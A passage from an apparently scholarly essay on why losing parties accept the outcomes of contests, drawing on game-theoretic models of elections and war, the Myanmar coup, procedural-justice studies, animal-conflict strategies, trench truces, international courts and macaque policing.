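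Takeuchi and Muramatsu (2026), in *Reexamining Sexual and Species Recognition in Butterflies*, doubt that butterflies hold contests at all. They found no evidence that a male butterfly can recognise another male as a rival. Each male may mistake the other for a possible mate and chase him until one gives up. If so, the speckled woods were not settling a dispute, and their behaviour does not help explain why losers accept results.

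Davies now thinks he accepted the idea of an arbitrary convention too quickly. The mathematics behind "owner wins" would equally support "intruder wins", under which territories would change hands endlessly, and he takes this as a sign that the model is too simple. His explanation is that patches of sunlight were plentiful in 1976 and soon fell vacant. Most of the males waiting in the treetops eventually got one, so no single patch was worth a serious fight.

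### The prospect of winning later

Losers may also accept the result because they expect to gain from future tosses. Suppose the two parties in the example will dispute a new prize of 100 every year, and that each values next year's payoffs at a fraction δ of this year's. A loser who accepts the toss gets nothing now but can expect a toss worth 48 in every later year. A loser who fights gets 30 now, but nobody will trust a toss again, so every later dispute becomes a fight worth 30. Accepting is better if 18δ/(1 − δ) is more than 30, so a loser whose δ is above 0.625 will accept the toss even if nobody else punishes defection.

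This assumes that winning once doesn't help the winner win again. But a government can use the army, the courts and the treasury to make sure it never loses, so elections are a harder case than the repeated toss.

Adam Przeworski argued in 1991 that parties might comply with election results out of self-interest. *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon, 2006) formalizes a version of this argument. Let p be a party's chance of taking power permanently by force, d the fraction of the country's value that this would destroy, and q the party's chance of winning each election. Before an election, the party prefers voting if q is at least (1 − d)p. A party that has just lost must wait a term for its next chance, so it accepts the result if δq is at least (1 − d)p, where δ is the weight it gives to the next term relative to the current one. If p and q are both 0.5 and d is 0.4, a δ of 0.6 is enough.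 With the same d, a party with a 90 percent chance of taking power by force would need δq to be at least 0.54, so it would have to expect to win more than half of all future elections.

Fearon objects that this argument does not require an election. A coin toss would be cheaper, and the parties could weight the coin to match their military strength. Elections would be a "bizarrely elaborate" way to pick a winner at random. His own explanation starts from the fact that citizens can depose a ruler only if enough of them protest together.

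In his simplest model, a ruler divides the country's income each year and keeps whatever she doesn't hand out. If everyone can see the whole division, the threat of a general revolt is enough to restrain her, even without elections. She could take everything and be overthrown, or take a little every year and stay in power. With δ at 0.9, she will settle for as little as a tenth of the income each year.

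Suppose that each citizen sees only their own share, and that small protests go unnoticed. The ruler can then cheat the citizens one at a time. Each victim knows that the others have no reason to join a protest and that protesting alone achieves nothing, so nobody protests, and the citizens all end up with nothing. They have much the same problem as the players in the electronic mail game.

When elections follow a fixed calendar, citizens all know if the ruler cancels one, and they know that the others know. If she holds the vote, each citizen can base their ballot on how she has treated them, and the published count combines what they know separately. If she then loses and refuses to leave, everyone can see that too. Everyone expects everyone else to revolt, so the revolt would succeed. The ruler gets nothing whether she leaves or stays, so she has no reason to stay.

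Elections also save the public from unnecessary revolts. A bad harvest may look like theft by the ruler, so without elections the public can keep her honest only by overthrowing her in bad years, including some in which she did nothing wrong. If bad luck strikes one year in ten and a revolt lowers the public's payoff by 20, the expected loss is 2 a year. With elections, the public can vote her out and has to revolt only if she refuses to leave.

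On this account, the vote changes the loser's prospects even if it reveals nothing about the army or anyone's courage. It lowers r by showing the loser's opponents when to act together. *Elections, Protest, and Alternation of Power* (Little, Tucker and LaGatta, 2013) examines why they should act at a particular vote share, such as half. In its model, the election is only a public signal of the ruler's popularity, and people are more willing to protest if they expect others to. For some results, both a large protest and a small one would be self-sustaining, and people use the legal threshold to judge which to expect. A ruler who falls below it leaves without a protest. This works only if the vote is informative and the citizens aren't too polarised. If many people would protest or stay home regardless of what others did, the size of the protest depends on the ruler's popularity, and the legal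 threshold loses its effect.

The threat of revolt also weakens when people can't agree on whether the ruler has broken the rules. Fearon regards subtle fraud as the weak point of his account, since a ruler who adds votes in a few districts gives no clear signal to revolt, although election observers' reports can help provide one. Ingham (2025), in *Institutional Forbearance as a Mechanism of Democratic Stability*, argues that even lawful acts can do damage if it isn't common knowledge that they are lawful. When only some citizens protest, the others may think the act was legal, or they may not care about the rules as long as their party benefits. The protesters can't tell which, so they are less sure of support the next time.

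The ruler in the 2006 models has no army of her own. In the published version, *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon 2011), the ruler's faction may command the troops. If voters reject the faction, it may do better by fighting than by leaving, and the winners can't credibly promise to compensate it later. The faction can have enough reason to leave peacefully if it belongs to a party that may win again. But voters then lose some control over the government, presumably because a party that expects to return has less to fear from being voted out.

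### Myanmar's generals

Myanmar's army allowed elections that it knew it might lose, and prepared to lose them. Generals had ruled the country since 1962. The constitution they introduced in 2008 reserved a quarter of the seats in parliament for the army and required more than three quarters of the votes for any important amendment. The army kept control of the ministries of defence, home affairs and border affairs. The constitution also barred the opposition leader Aung San Suu Kyi from the presidency because her children were British citizens.

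In 2015, Aung San Suu Kyi's party won three quarters of the elected seats in Myanmar. It promptly created a new post for her, "State Counsellor", above the president. The generals thought this unconstitutional and signaled that they might stage a coup, but they backed down. Fearon and Francois (2026), in *A Theory of Elite-Initiated Democratization, Illustrated With the Case of Myanmar*, take this as evidence that a written constitution does not by itself protect an army that has given up office. The new government can change the terms a little at a time, stopping just short of what would provoke a coup.

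Their basic model shows why this should discourage an army from ever holding elections. Suppose ruling is worth 100 to the army, and after giving up office it would have an 80 percent chance of retaking power. An elected government needs to offer the army only slightly more than 80 to prevent a coup. The army foresees this, so it keeps power and the 100, even if democracy would bring in enough foreign money to make both sides richer. It makes the same choice however little strength it would lose by giving up office.

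An army can avoid the problem by keeping direct control of some of the country's wealth, which the government could take only by risking violent conflict. Myanmar's generals continued to run the department that administers the country. People connected to the army controlled the jade trade, worth an estimated $31 billion in 2014, equal to about half of official national income. The generals' families and friends also ran the conglomerates through which much foreign investment passed. After 2015, the army and the government shared power rather than taking turns holding it.

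The arrangement lasted through one full term. Suu Kyi's government disappointed many of its supporters, and the army may have expected its own party to recover. In November 2020 she won by a larger margin, including in places where soldiers and their families lived. The army alleged fraud, but nobody produced evidence of it. On 1 February 2021 the army arrested her and took power, and a civil war followed. By the beginning of 2026 the army controlled less than half the country and organised elections there without the main opposition parties.

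Fearon and Francois don't think the government provoked the coup by asking for too much. In their model, an army will tolerate a slow decline in its power, but a clear sign that democracy is about to become permanent can make it stage a coup while it still can. The 2020 election may have been such a sign. It also showed the generals that they were unlikely to win a future election, even against an unimpressive government. They had little to gain by waiting, and they still controlled the army, so r was high. They may also have had less to fear from sanctions, because the army's expulsion of about 750,000 Rohingya, which began in 2017, had already damaged relations with the West.

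The civil war suggests that the generals overestimated their chances of winning, or at least underestimated how much they would lose by fighting. The election revealed how many people opposed them, but it did not convince them of how many would fight.

### Whether fairness is enough

Most people on the losing side of an election have no army and will never hold office. *Losers' Consent* (Anderson, Blais and colleagues, 2005) used surveys from many democracies to study how such people feel about losing. Those who had voted for losing parties were less satisfied with democracy than those who had voted for winners, and less likely to think the election was fair. The difference was larger in new democracies and tended to be smaller in systems that gave losing parties some share of power.

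These surveys measure feelings, but even unhappy losers nearly always obey the new government. Losing may not be what makes them unhappy. Peter Esaiasson's *Electoral Losers Revisited* (2011) compared the same voters' attitudes before and after elections in established democracies. Much of the gap in satisfaction between winners and losers arose because winners usually became more satisfied, while losers mostly stayed about as satisfied as before.

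Psychologists who study procedural justice ask whether people accept unwelcome decisions more readily when they think the procedure was fair. In an experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990), an experimenter set participants a target for a task. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter chose the target, some only after the choice was final, and some not at all. People who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but even those who spoke afterward thought it fairer than those who never spoke did.

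*Justice at the Millennium* (Colquitt et al., 2001) combined 183 studies, mostly of workplaces. People's satisfaction with an outcome correlated at about 0.5 with how fair they thought the procedure was, and at about 0.6 with how fair they thought the outcome was. An earlier review of 45 samples (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) found that the procedure matters most to people who get a bad outcome, which is encouraging for anyone who designs a conflict substitute.

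The closest test of the compliance condition comes from American courts that sent lawsuits to non-binding arbitration. The litigants had real money at stake, and either side could legally defect by rejecting the award and demanding a trial. *Individual and Corporate Dispute Resolution* (Lind, Kulik et al., 1993) found that both people and companies were more likely to accept the award if they thought the hearing had been fair. But people may also call a hearing fair because they liked the award. A fair hearing may also persuade them that they would lose at trial, in which case the hearing would be another contest that reveals strength.

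More recent work is less optimistic. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2019) reports many experiments on political decisions. Fair procedures made people more willing to accept a decision, but getting the decision they wanted had by far the strongest effect. Nagin and Telep (2017) reviewed research on policing and found that people who feel fairly treated tend to obey the law, but found little evidence that fair treatment causes them to obey it.

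Felt fairness may also matter less as the stakes rise. In the running example, the loser of a fair toss accepts the result only if it would rather give up an expected 30 than break its word. If the prize and the cost of fighting both grow tenfold, it must be willing to give up 300. People may feel more bound by their word in important matters, but their sense of obligation probably doesn't always grow in proportion.

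Moral stakes can have a similar effect. In 2000, American agents seized Elián González, a six-year-old Cuban boy, from his relatives in Miami so that he could return to his father. Skitka and Mullen (2002) surveyed Americans before the raid, soon after it, and after the boy returned to Cuba. Those with strong moral convictions about where he belonged judged the decision by whether it matched those convictions. Their earlier views of how fair the authorities were made little difference.

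Leaders who lose can also change how their followers see the procedure. When Donald Trump lost the 2020 American presidential election, he said his opponents had stolen it, and in later polls about two thirds of Republicans said Joe Biden had not won legitimately. In *Elite Rhetoric Can Undermine Democratic Norms*, Clayton, Davis and colleagues (2021) showed people some of Trump's statements about the election. Those who approved of him became less confident in elections, but no more supportive of political violence.

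Biden took office even though Trump disputed the result. Courts rejected Trump's lawsuits, state officials of both parties certified the count, and the armed forces stayed out of the dispute, so the supporters who stormed the Capitol on 6 January 2021 had little chance of keeping him in power. Myanmar's generals, who made much the same complaint about their own country's election, controlled the army and used it to seize power twelve days after Biden's inauguration.

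## How cheap it is to defect

The cheapness of defection is how much a party can gain by breaking the rules before the other side can respond. The compliance condition leaves this out because it assumes that both sides are ready for the fight after a lost contest. But a party that breaks the rules can usually choose when to do so, and it keeps whatever it gains until the others notice and react. Myanmar's soldiers, for example, made their arrests before dawn, a few hours before the newly elected parliament was due to meet.

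Part of the gain from defecting is first-strike advantage. In the running example, the loser of the coin toss can expect 30 from a fight at even odds. If attacking without warning raises its chance of winning to 60 percent, it can expect 40, so sanctions that would have deterred an open challenge are no longer enough.

The speed of detection matters most for cheating, since attacks are hard to miss. Suppose the parties toss a coin for a new prize every year, and A secretly weights the coin to win 68 percent of the time. A gains 18 a year compared with fair tosses. Once B finds out, the tosses stop and the yearly fights resume. A fight is worth 30 to A and a fair toss is worth 48, so A then loses 18 a year. If A values next year's payoffs at nine tenths of this year's, A benefits from the fraud only if it stays hidden for at least seven years.

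A party also gains less by defecting if the harm can be undone. If B can recover everything A won with the weighted coin, A gains very little, however long the fraud lasts. A court can order a refund or a new election, but nobody can revive a dead soldier, and a party that has seized a mountain pass may have become too strong to dislodge.

### Mice, Hawks and Retaliators

Biologists used to explain restraint in animal fights as good for the species, because all-out fighting would injure too many animals. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) asked whether restraint could benefit the individual animal. They simulated contests in which two equally strong animals take turns. On each turn, an animal can make a conventional move such as a threat or a push, make a dangerous move, or retreat. Each dangerous move has a 10 percent chance of seriously injuring the opponent,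 who then retreats.

"The Logic of Animal Conflict" simulates fights between five strategies. Mouse never makes a dangerous move and runs from any opponent that does. Hawk makes only dangerous moves until it is seriously injured or its opponent leaves. Bully attacks opponents that don't hit back and runs from those that keep hitting. Retaliator makes conventional moves but answers every dangerous move with another. Prober-Retaliator does the same, but 5 percent of the time it makes an unprovoked dangerous move, and it keeps attacking if the opponent doesn't hit back.

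An animal gains 60 points for winning and loses 100 for a serious injury, 2 for a scratch and none for retreating unhurt. Animals that avoid serious injury also gain up to 20 points for ending the contest quickly. Maynard Smith and Price ran 2,000 contests for each of the fifteen pairings. The table gives the average payoff to the strategy on the left against the strategy at the top.

| | Retaliator | Prober-Retaliator | Bully | Hawk | Mouse |
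|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliator | 29.0 | 23.1 | 57.1 | −22.3 | 29.0 |
| Prober-Retaliator | 26.9 | 21.9 | 59.4 | −20.1 | 56.7 |
| Bully | 11.9 | 11.2 | 41.5 | 4.9 | 80.0 |
| Hawk | −18.1 | −18.9 | 74.6 | −19.5 | 80.0 |
| Mouse | 29.0 | 17.2 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 29.0 |

If nearly every animal in a population uses one strategy, a newcomer will meet that strategy in almost every contest, so that strategy's column shows which newcomers would spread. Among Hawks, a Hawk averages −19.5 and a Mouse, which leaves, averages 19.5, so a population of Hawks doesn't last. Among Retaliators, a Hawk averages −18.1 and a Retaliator averages 29. No strategy does better there than Retaliator, but Mouse does equally well because neither ever starts a dangerous fight.

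Hawks do badly against Retaliators because striking first gains them little. If both animals fight dangerously and each blow has a 10 percent chance of ending the contest, the first to strike wins only about 53 percent of the time. If each blow had a 90 percent chance, the first to strike would win about 91 percent of the time, because its opponent would seldom get to hit back. Attacking a Retaliator would then have an average payoff of at least 45, compared with 29 for restraint. Maynard Smith and Price noted that weapons this deadly would favour pre-emptive strikes and make Hawk stable. Hawk would also be stable if retreating were as bad as being injured, as it is for animals that fight only one battle in their lives.

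In 1975, Gale and Eaves pointed out that a mixture of Hawks and Bullies is also stable, which Maynard Smith and Parker acknowledged a year later. With the payoffs in the table, about 58 percent of the animals in this mixture would be Hawks, and each animal would gain an average of about 20 per contest instead of 29. So the same weapons and prizes can support either a peaceful population or a violent one, depending on how the animals' ancestors behaved.

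A peaceful population can also lose its protection slowly. *Selfregulation of Behaviour in Animal Societies* (Schuster, Sigmund and colleagues, 1981) showed that because Mice do as well as Retaliators when nobody attacks, their numbers can grow by chance until aggression is advantageous again. With the payoffs in the table, Prober-Retaliators do better than Retaliators once Mice make up 7 percent of the population. The threshold is 25 percent Mice for Bullies and 48 percent for Hawks. The aggressive animals then drive out the Mice, Retaliators recover, and the cycle can start again. Occasional provocations would keep the number of Mice down, so a few small fights may help preserve the peace.

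### Dishonest faces

Animals that settle contests by display can cheat by displaying strength they don't have. Maynard Smith and Price suggested that if animals avoid reckless opponents, some will benefit from faking a wild rage, and others will then benefit from calling the bluff.

The paper wasp *Polistes dominulus* has black spots on its face. Wasps whose spots are more numerous and have wavier edges tend to be larger and to rank higher in the colony. Growing such spots probably takes few resources, so that alone would not keep small wasps from having them. Tibbetts and Dale (2004), in *A socially enforced signal of quality in a paper wasp*, altered some wasps' markings with model-aeroplane paint and staged contests between pairs of strangers. Winners were considerably more aggressive towards losers with altered faces than towards losers with unaltered ones. Paint that preserved a wasp's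 natural spots did not make fights worse, according to Science News' *Paper wasps object to dishonest face spots*, so the paint itself was not the cause.

A weak wasp therefore gains little from a face that signals strength, because the first serious contest exposes it. In *Social Punishment of Dishonest Signalers Caused by Mismatch between Signal and Behavior*, Tibbetts and Izzo (2010) traced the aggression to a mismatch between how a wasp looked and how it behaved. The dominant wasp may simply keep attacking a rival until the rival's behaviour settles which of them is stronger, which would not require it to care about honesty.

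*Real-time social selection maintains honesty of a dynamic visual signal* reports a similar experiment on a cichlid fish with a stripe across its face. Fish with artificially darkened stripes received 2.6 times as much aggression as controls, and sooner. Fish with paled stripes received 1.5 times as much, so other fish seem to punish any false signal, whether or not it exaggerates. The wasp result doesn't hold everywhere. *Geographic Variation in the Status Signals of Polistes dominulus Paper Wasps* (Tibbetts, Skaldina and colleagues, 2011) reports that the markings vary by region, and wasps in some populations don't seem to use them as signals.

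### When power is about to shift

A party may break an agreement it finds acceptable today if waiting will make it weaker. Powell considers two states that divide a benefit worth 1 every year. The rising state would win a war this year with probability p, and a war in any later year with probability p + Δ. War permanently destroys a fraction d of the benefit, and the winner takes the rest.

Once the rising state has grown stronger, it will accept no less than (p + Δ)(1 − d) a year, since it could expect that much from a war. The declining state can then keep at most 1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d). If it fights now, it can expect (1 − p)(1 − d) a year. As long as it cares enough about the future, it will fight now if

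Δ(1 − d) > d.

With d at 0.2, a shift of more than 0.25 is enough. Suppose the rising state's chance of winning will go from 40 percent to 70 percent. By fighting now, the declining state gets 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 a year on average. If it waits, it can later keep no more than 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44 a year. The rising state would promise it more, but would have no reason to keep the promise later. The rising state could also hand over this year's entire benefit, but that prevents war only if the declining state values next year's payoffs at less than about 93 percent of this year's. If the rising state's chance goes up only to 60 percent, the declining state can keep 0.52 a year by waiting, so it has no reason to fight.

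First-strike advantages cause war in the same way, because a state that chooses to negotiate gives its opponent the chance to strike first. Attacking first raises a state's chance of winning by some amount f, and being attacked first lowers it by the same amount. Powell shows that no division will satisfy both states if 2f(1 − d) > d. If two states are evenly matched, with d at 0.2 and f at 0.15, attacking first is worth 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 to each of them, and no division can give both more than half.

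The prize may itself be a source of power, as the Golan Heights were in 1967. Powell credits Fearon with showing that a state can give up such territory gradually without war, as long as each piece shifts the odds only slightly. A mountain pass is harder to divide. In Powell's version of the model, war requires a sudden jump in the odds of at least d/(1 − d), which is again 0.25 when d is 0.2. A contest for a fortress should therefore be harder to uphold than a contest for farmland of the same value.

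*The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev, 2006) argues that large, rapid shifts of power are necessary for this kind of war but not sufficient. Fighting must be able to solve the commitment problem without eliminating one side, since 67 of the 104 interstate wars between 1816 and 1991 ended without total victory. In the paper's model, a war is a series of battles, and the two sides can make peace after any of them. Surprise helps the attacker in only one battle, so the prospect of a long war would deter an attack. But the victim can't credibly threaten a long war, because after the first battle it too would rather settle, and this makes a surprise attack less risky for the attacker.

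Historians can seldom separate the effects of commitment problems from those of private information, because most crises involve both. In *Rationalist Experiments on War*, Quek (2015) separated them using laboratory bargaining games. Conflict was much more common when players faced a commitment problem. When power was shifting, private information made no significant difference. This supports Powell's emphasis on commitment, though private information may matter more when power is stable. Players in a laboratory also risk far less than governments do.

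Quek compared these results with Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941. Japanese planners expected their navy, then about 70 percent as strong as the American one, to fall to about 30 percent by 1944. They also hoped to gain a lot from surprise, so both of Powell's conditions favoured war.

### Trench truces and poison gas

On quiet stretches of the Western Front in the First World War, soldiers on both sides often avoided killing each other. Tony Ashworth gathered the evidence from diaries, letters and interviews in *Trench Warfare 1914–1918* (1980), and Robert Axelrod made it a central case in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). Gunners shelled the same spot at the same hour each day so that enemy soldiers could avoid it. Snipers fired repeatedly at one point on a wall to show what they could have hit. French troops in some quiet sectors fired two shots for every one fired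 at them, but never fired first.

Breaking such a truce gained a battalion very little. A sudden barrage might kill a few men but would not move the line, and the survivors could fire back within minutes. The same units often faced each other for weeks, so the side that was attacked had plenty of time to take revenge.

The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Methodology as Ideology* (2008), objects that soldiers had little reason to shoot even without the threat of retaliation, since shooting put them in danger and did nothing to protect them. If he is right, the truces show that people keep rules they have little wish to break, and they are weaker evidence that retaliation kept the peace than Axelrod thought. Retaliation may still have mattered when a new unit arrived eager to fight.

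The generals wanted the truces to end, but soldiers ordered to fire could miss on purpose. British commanders therefore ordered raids, in which between ten and two hundred men entered the enemy's trenches to kill or capture the defenders. The men could not easily fake a raid, because headquarters expected prisoners or casualties. Raids also depended on surprise, so the other side could no longer rely on the usual routine, and each raid left deaths to avenge. The truces largely collapsed. The generals could ignore the retaliation because it fell on the men in the trenches.

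Political leaders controlled the use of gas in the Second World War, and they had their own cities to worry about. Germany and Britain both had large stocks of gas and bombers to deliver it, and their soldiers carried masks. A surprise gas attack would have killed many people without preventing retaliation. The victims would have known within hours what had happened, and because the ban was complete, any use of gas would obviously have broken it.

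Other armies' use of gas suggests that the threat of retaliation mattered. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used it in China, both against armies that could not retaliate with gas. Germany murdered prisoners with gas in its extermination camps, so moral scruples hardly explain its restraint on the battlefield.

Germany also had a larger first-strike advantage than it realised. Its chemists had developed nerve agents, which can kill through the skin, and the Allies had nothing like them. But when Hitler discussed gas with his advisers in 1943, the chemist Otto Ambros warned him that the Allies might have these agents too.

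Britain's restraint was conditional. In 1940 its army prepared to use mustard gas against German troops if they landed on British beaches. A successful invasion would have left Britain with little to lose from retaliation. In July 1944, with flying bombs falling on London, Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider gas attacks on Germany. They advised against it, partly because Germany would retaliate. In *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), Jeffrey Legro gives less weight to retaliation. He argues that most officers disliked gas and had not built their plans around it, so they had little wish to use it in the first place. Gelman raises a similar objection about the trench truces.

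Fast detection can also be dangerous if it is inaccurate. In December 1943, German bombers sank an American ship in the Italian port of Bari. The ship was secretly carrying mustard bombs, and the mustard killed more than eighty servicemen. Doctors didn't know at first what had poisoned them. The Allies could have blamed a German gas attack and retaliated, but a medical investigator traced the mustard to the ship's own cargo.

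### Hostages, bonds and disarmament

Parties can make defection less attractive by putting up something valuable beforehand. In the running example, the loser of the coin toss gains 30 by fighting. Suppose each side deposits a bond of 30 with someone they both trust. The loser gets its bond back only if it accepts the result, so it no longer gains anything by fighting. The bond can be worth less than the prize, as long as it covers the gain from defecting, rV − c. For a prize of 1,000 with the same costs and odds, the bond would have to be 480.

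If a bond is too small, the loser can treat it as a fee for fighting. With a bond of 20, the loser can forfeit it, fight, and still come out 10 ahead. The same bond would deter a party with only a 40 percent chance of winning, because that party would gain just 20 from the fight before losing the bond. Equal bonds therefore restrain the weaker party more than the stronger one.

Whoever holds a pledge may also be tempted to invent a violation in order to keep what was pledged. *Credible Commitments* (1983), by the economist Oliver Williamson, therefore recommends pledges that are worth a lot to the giver but little to the holder.

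Rulers used to give their children as hostages. The emperor Charles V captured Francis I of France at the battle of Pavia in 1525 and released him the next year in return for a promise to hand over Burgundy. Francis left his two eldest sons, aged eight and six, in his place. Once home, he repudiated the treaty, saying he had signed it under duress. Charles held the boys for more than four years, then released them for a ransom of two million gold crowns, a price Francis was willing to pay to keep Burgundy. Charles could have threatened to kill the boys, but carrying out the threat would have lost him the ransom and his only hold over their father.

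Disarmament makes defection less rewarding because a party without weapons gains little by attacking. It also doesn't require anyone to hold a pledge. But disarming can itself shift power. If one side gives up its weapons much faster than the other, the odds may change by more than d/(1 − d), and on Powell's account that side will do better to fight while it still can. Small steps that each side can check reduce this danger.

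Civil wars seldom allow such balanced steps. Rebels usually have to disband their forces, while the government keeps an army. In *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997), Barbara Walter found that 55 percent of interstate wars between 1940 and 1990 ended in negotiated settlements, but only 20 percent of civil wars did. She attributed the difference to the danger fighters face after they disarm.

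## Enforcement by third parties

Fighters would disarm more readily if someone else could protect them afterwards. Third parties can support a substitute for conflict as judges who name the winner, witnesses who make breaches visible, or enforcers who punish breaches. A modern state fills all three roles when its courts hear a lawsuit in public and its bailiffs evict the loser, so people tend to credit the courts with the bailiffs' enforcement.

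In the running example, the loser of the coin flip can still expect 30 from fighting. A penalty of 30 removes the temptation if an enforcer always imposes it on whoever starts the fight. But each side will accuse the other, and if the enforcer can identify the culprit only half the time, the penalty has to be 60. With a reliable witness, 30 is enough.

### When a ruling is enough

Suppose fighting costs each side 60 instead of 20. At even odds, a fight is now worth −10 to each, so either side would give up if it were sure the other would fight. But each hopes the other will give up first, which makes this a game of Chicken. If they would share the prize when both back down, and neither can tell what the other will do, each will insist on the whole prize five times in six. They then fight in 69 percent of such disputes, and each gets about 8 on average. If a court instead picks a winner at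 even odds, and both sides expect the winner to insist, the loser gives way, so they never fight and each gets 50 on average.

Tom Ginsburg and Richard McAdams use this reasoning in *Adjudicating in Anarchy* (2004) to explain why states obey courts that cannot punish them. A ruling shows both states which of them will stand firm. It can also settle a disputed fact or clarify a vague custom, which changes what each state expects the other to fight for. On this account the court needs no enforcer, but it can help only where the compliance condition already holds without sanctions. If fighting costs only 20, the state that loses the case will fight despite the ruling.

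*Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance* (McAdams and Nadler, 2005) describes an experiment with a similar game. Players tended to follow a third party's suggestion about who should give way, even when the suggestion came from a spinner.

### The International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice in The Hague hears disputes between states. It grew out of the idea that a world court could be an alternative to war, as one of its judges recalled in the lecture *The Role of the World Court Today*. *Adjudication and the International Order* points out that international courts have no equivalent of a state to enforce their rulings by force. A state that wins a case can ask the United Nations Security Council for help, but any permanent member can veto the request. In 1986 the Court ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua,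 and the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply.

States nevertheless obey most of the Court's judgments, at least in part. Colter Paulson (2004) reviewed the final judgments since 1987 and found incomplete compliance in about a third of the cases, usually because of delay or half-measures. Aloysius Llamzon (2007) concluded that states had complied substantially, if imperfectly, with nearly all of the recent judgments. Both reviews cover few cases, and the result depends on how much delay a reviewer excuses.

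Some losing states have given up valuable land. In 1994 the Court awarded Chad the Aouzou Strip, a stretch of desert that Libya's army had occupied for about two decades. Libya withdrew within four months, as United Nations observers confirmed. Chad had routed Libyan forces elsewhere in 1987, so Libya had reason to doubt that it would win another war. The Court awarded the oil-rich Bakassi peninsula to Cameroon in 2002, but Nigeria withdrew its troops only in 2006, after the two presidents signed an agreement that the United Nations and four Western governments witnessed. Colombia, by contrast, declared that a 2012 ruling on its sea border with Nicaragua was inapplicable, and it left the treaty that had given the Court jurisdiction.

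Compliance rates are weak evidence about disputes that never reach the Court, because states largely choose which cases to submit. Suppose states would obey a ruling in 90 percent of minor disputes but only 20 percent of major ones, and that they submit eighteen minor disputes and two major ones. The overall compliance rate will then be about 83 percent, far above the rate for major disputes. If states instead settle their easy disputes privately and submit the hard ones, the compliance rate will understate how often they would obey rulings across all disputes.

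Posner and Yoo (2005) argue that international tribunals are most effective when they depend on the states that use them. An arbitrator whom both sides have picked for a single case, and who hopes to be picked again, has good reason to find a result that both will accept. But such tribunals also tend to receive cases that the parties already want to settle, and Posner and Yoo acknowledge that selection effects rule out a firm conclusion.

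### Election observers as witnesses

*Information and Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Marinov and Hyde, 2014) argues that election observers can help citizens enforce fair elections, even though observers can't name the winner or punish anyone. In a new democracy, the opposition is likely to allege fraud whether or not there was any, so a government gains little by holding a clean election. A credible report from observers helps citizens act together against real fraud and discredits a losing party that alleges fraud falsely. Marinov and Hyde found that protests after elections were more likely, and lasted longer, when international observers had criticised the vote. Serious fraud could have caused both the criticism and the protests, so this pattern alone doesn't show how much the reports contributed to the protests.

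*The Observer Effect in International Politics* (Hyde, 2007) provides better evidence that witnesses matter, from Armenia's 2003 presidential election. Observers visited polling stations chosen almost at random. In the first round, the president's share of the vote was about six percentage points lower at the stations they visited than at the others, which suggests that their presence deterred some fraud there.

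Witnesses can be wrong, and even when they are right, the losing side may not accept the result. International observers broadly praised Kenya's presidential election in August 2017, but three weeks later Kenya's Supreme Court annulled it because of irregularities in how officials had transmitted the results. Observers reported no major irregularities in Myanmar's 2020 election, but the army still staged a coup.

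### Macaques that break up fights

When two pigtailed macaques fight, a powerful third monkey may act as an enforcer by stepping between them, threatening both, or simply approaching. It stops the fight without taking sides or deciding who gets the food or resting place.

Flack, de Waal and Krakauer (2005), in *Social Structure, Robustness, and Policing Cost in a Cognitively Sophisticated Species*, recorded 447 impartial interventions in fights among a captive group of 84 animals in Georgia. The interveners ended or calmed the fight 189 times and met with aggression 37 times. Animals that took sides met with aggression more often, in 164 of 1,135 cases. Three adult males and the top-ranking female made nearly three quarters of the successful impartial interventions, almost always in fights between animals unrelated to them.

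The interveners seldom had to use much force because the other macaques already accepted them as stronger. A subordinate macaque signals this acceptance by silently baring its teeth at a dominant one, often when nothing is in dispute. Flack and colleagues measured an animal's power by how many of these signals it received and how evenly they came from the rest of the group. Most macaques had similar, modest scores, while a few scored far higher. These few could police effectively with little effort or risk, but weaker animals that tried it often failed and sometimes suffered for it. This suggests that policing may arise only where power is very unequal.

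Flack, Krakauer and de Waal (2005), in *Robustness mechanisms in primate societies*, tested what policing did for the group by shutting the three males indoors for ten hours at a time, on randomly chosen days about two weeks apart. The rest of the group could still see and hear them, and no other monkey took over the policing. Without the males, the group had about 7.3 conflicts an hour, hardly more than the usual 7.1, but the conflicts were more intense, drew in more animals and involved more biting. The monkeys also groomed and played less, and were less likely to make up after a fight.

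Flack and colleagues considered whether the monkeys were instead competing for the missing males' rank. If so, low-ranking animals should have attacked their superiors more often, but they did so less. The group also did no worse after vets removed a sick, low-ranking female, so losing a member was not enough to cause the problem. But the males differed from the female in strength as well as in policing, and all the evidence comes from one captive group over one summer.

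Policing also benefited monkeys that weren't fighting. In *Policing stabilizes construction of social niches in primates* (Flack, Girvan and colleagues, 2006), the remaining monkeys had fewer grooming and play partners when the policing males were away, even after the analysis excluded partnerships with those males. They presumably kept to familiar partners because a quarrel with anyone else could escalate.

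Enforcers may not have to be impartial. *Policing in Nonhuman Primates* (Beisner and McCowan, 2013) argues that rhesus macaques can also control conflict by taking sides, for instance by supporting an animal that isn't a relative. An enforcer that takes sides still needs a rule for choosing which side to support, and applying that rule would make it partly a judge.

### Trial by battle

In England between the Norman Conquest and 1179, courts settled many disputes over land by combat. If the judges could not tell who owned the land, each party sent a champion, usually a hired fighter, to fight with a short club and a small shield in front of a crowd. The claimant's champion had to kill his opponent or make him surrender by crying "craven". The champion of the person already holding the land could also win by lasting until the stars came out. Champions rarely died in these fights. The court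 then declared that the land belonged to the party whose champion had won, and the king ordered the sheriff to put that party in possession of it.

The combats themselves were much like the fights between champions by which armies tried to avoid a battle, though Leeson (2011), in *Trial by Battle*, treats the two as unrelated. Comparing them helps show what enforcement adds. When Sparta and Argos disagreed about who had won at Thyrea, no third party could give a verdict or carry it out, and the two armies fought. To defy the verdict, an English landholder whose champion lost would have had to resist the sheriff and, behind him, the king, and the champion's strength had no bearing on how well the landholder could do that.

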